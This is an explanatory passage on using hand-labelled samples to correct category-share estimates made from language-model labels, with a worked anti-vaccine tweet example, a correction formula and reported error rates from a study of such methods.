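The hand-labelled texts can also correct an estimate of a category's share made from the model's labels. Suppose a model marks 3,000 of 10,000 tweets as anti-vaccine, or 30%. In a random sample of 400 of those 10,000 tweets, it marks 120 as anti-vaccine and people mark 100. The model overstates the share by 20 in 400, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 25%.

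Nakamura and colleagues use this kind of adjustment to estimate how many texts are ambiguous. For labels, it replaces the model's label $\hat{Y}_i$ for each text with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi}\left(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i\right)$$

where $Y_i$ is the human label, $S_i$ is 1 if text $i$ is in the sample and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the chance of being sampled, here 0.04. Each error found in the sample therefore stands for 25 errors in the collection.

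The model's labels help more when the model is more accurate. Suppose the 20-tweet difference came from 40 false alarms and 20 misses, which makes the model 85% accurate. The corrected estimate would then have a 95% interval of about ±3.8 points. Using only the 400 human labels would give ±4.2 points, so the other 9,600 labels would narrow the interval by only about 0.4 points on either side. With 15 false alarms and 5 misses, the model would be 95% accurate and the interval would shrink to about ±2.2 points.

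*Large Language Model Hacking* tested two more elaborate methods of this type. Without correction, the models' labels showed a difference for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where none existed, even when the researchers mixed in some human labels. One method, confidence-driven inference, reduced this to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, but it raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

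Using only human labels often worked better than including the model's. With 100 human labels, the rate of false differences was around 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model.

That comparison favours human labels in two ways. The sample could be as much as 70% of a dataset, and a sample that large will usually reproduce the dataset's result. In a collection of a million posts, 1,000 labels would miss many small differences that labelling every post would reveal. The models were also no newer than 2025, and more accurate ones would gain more from a correction, as the tweet example shows.
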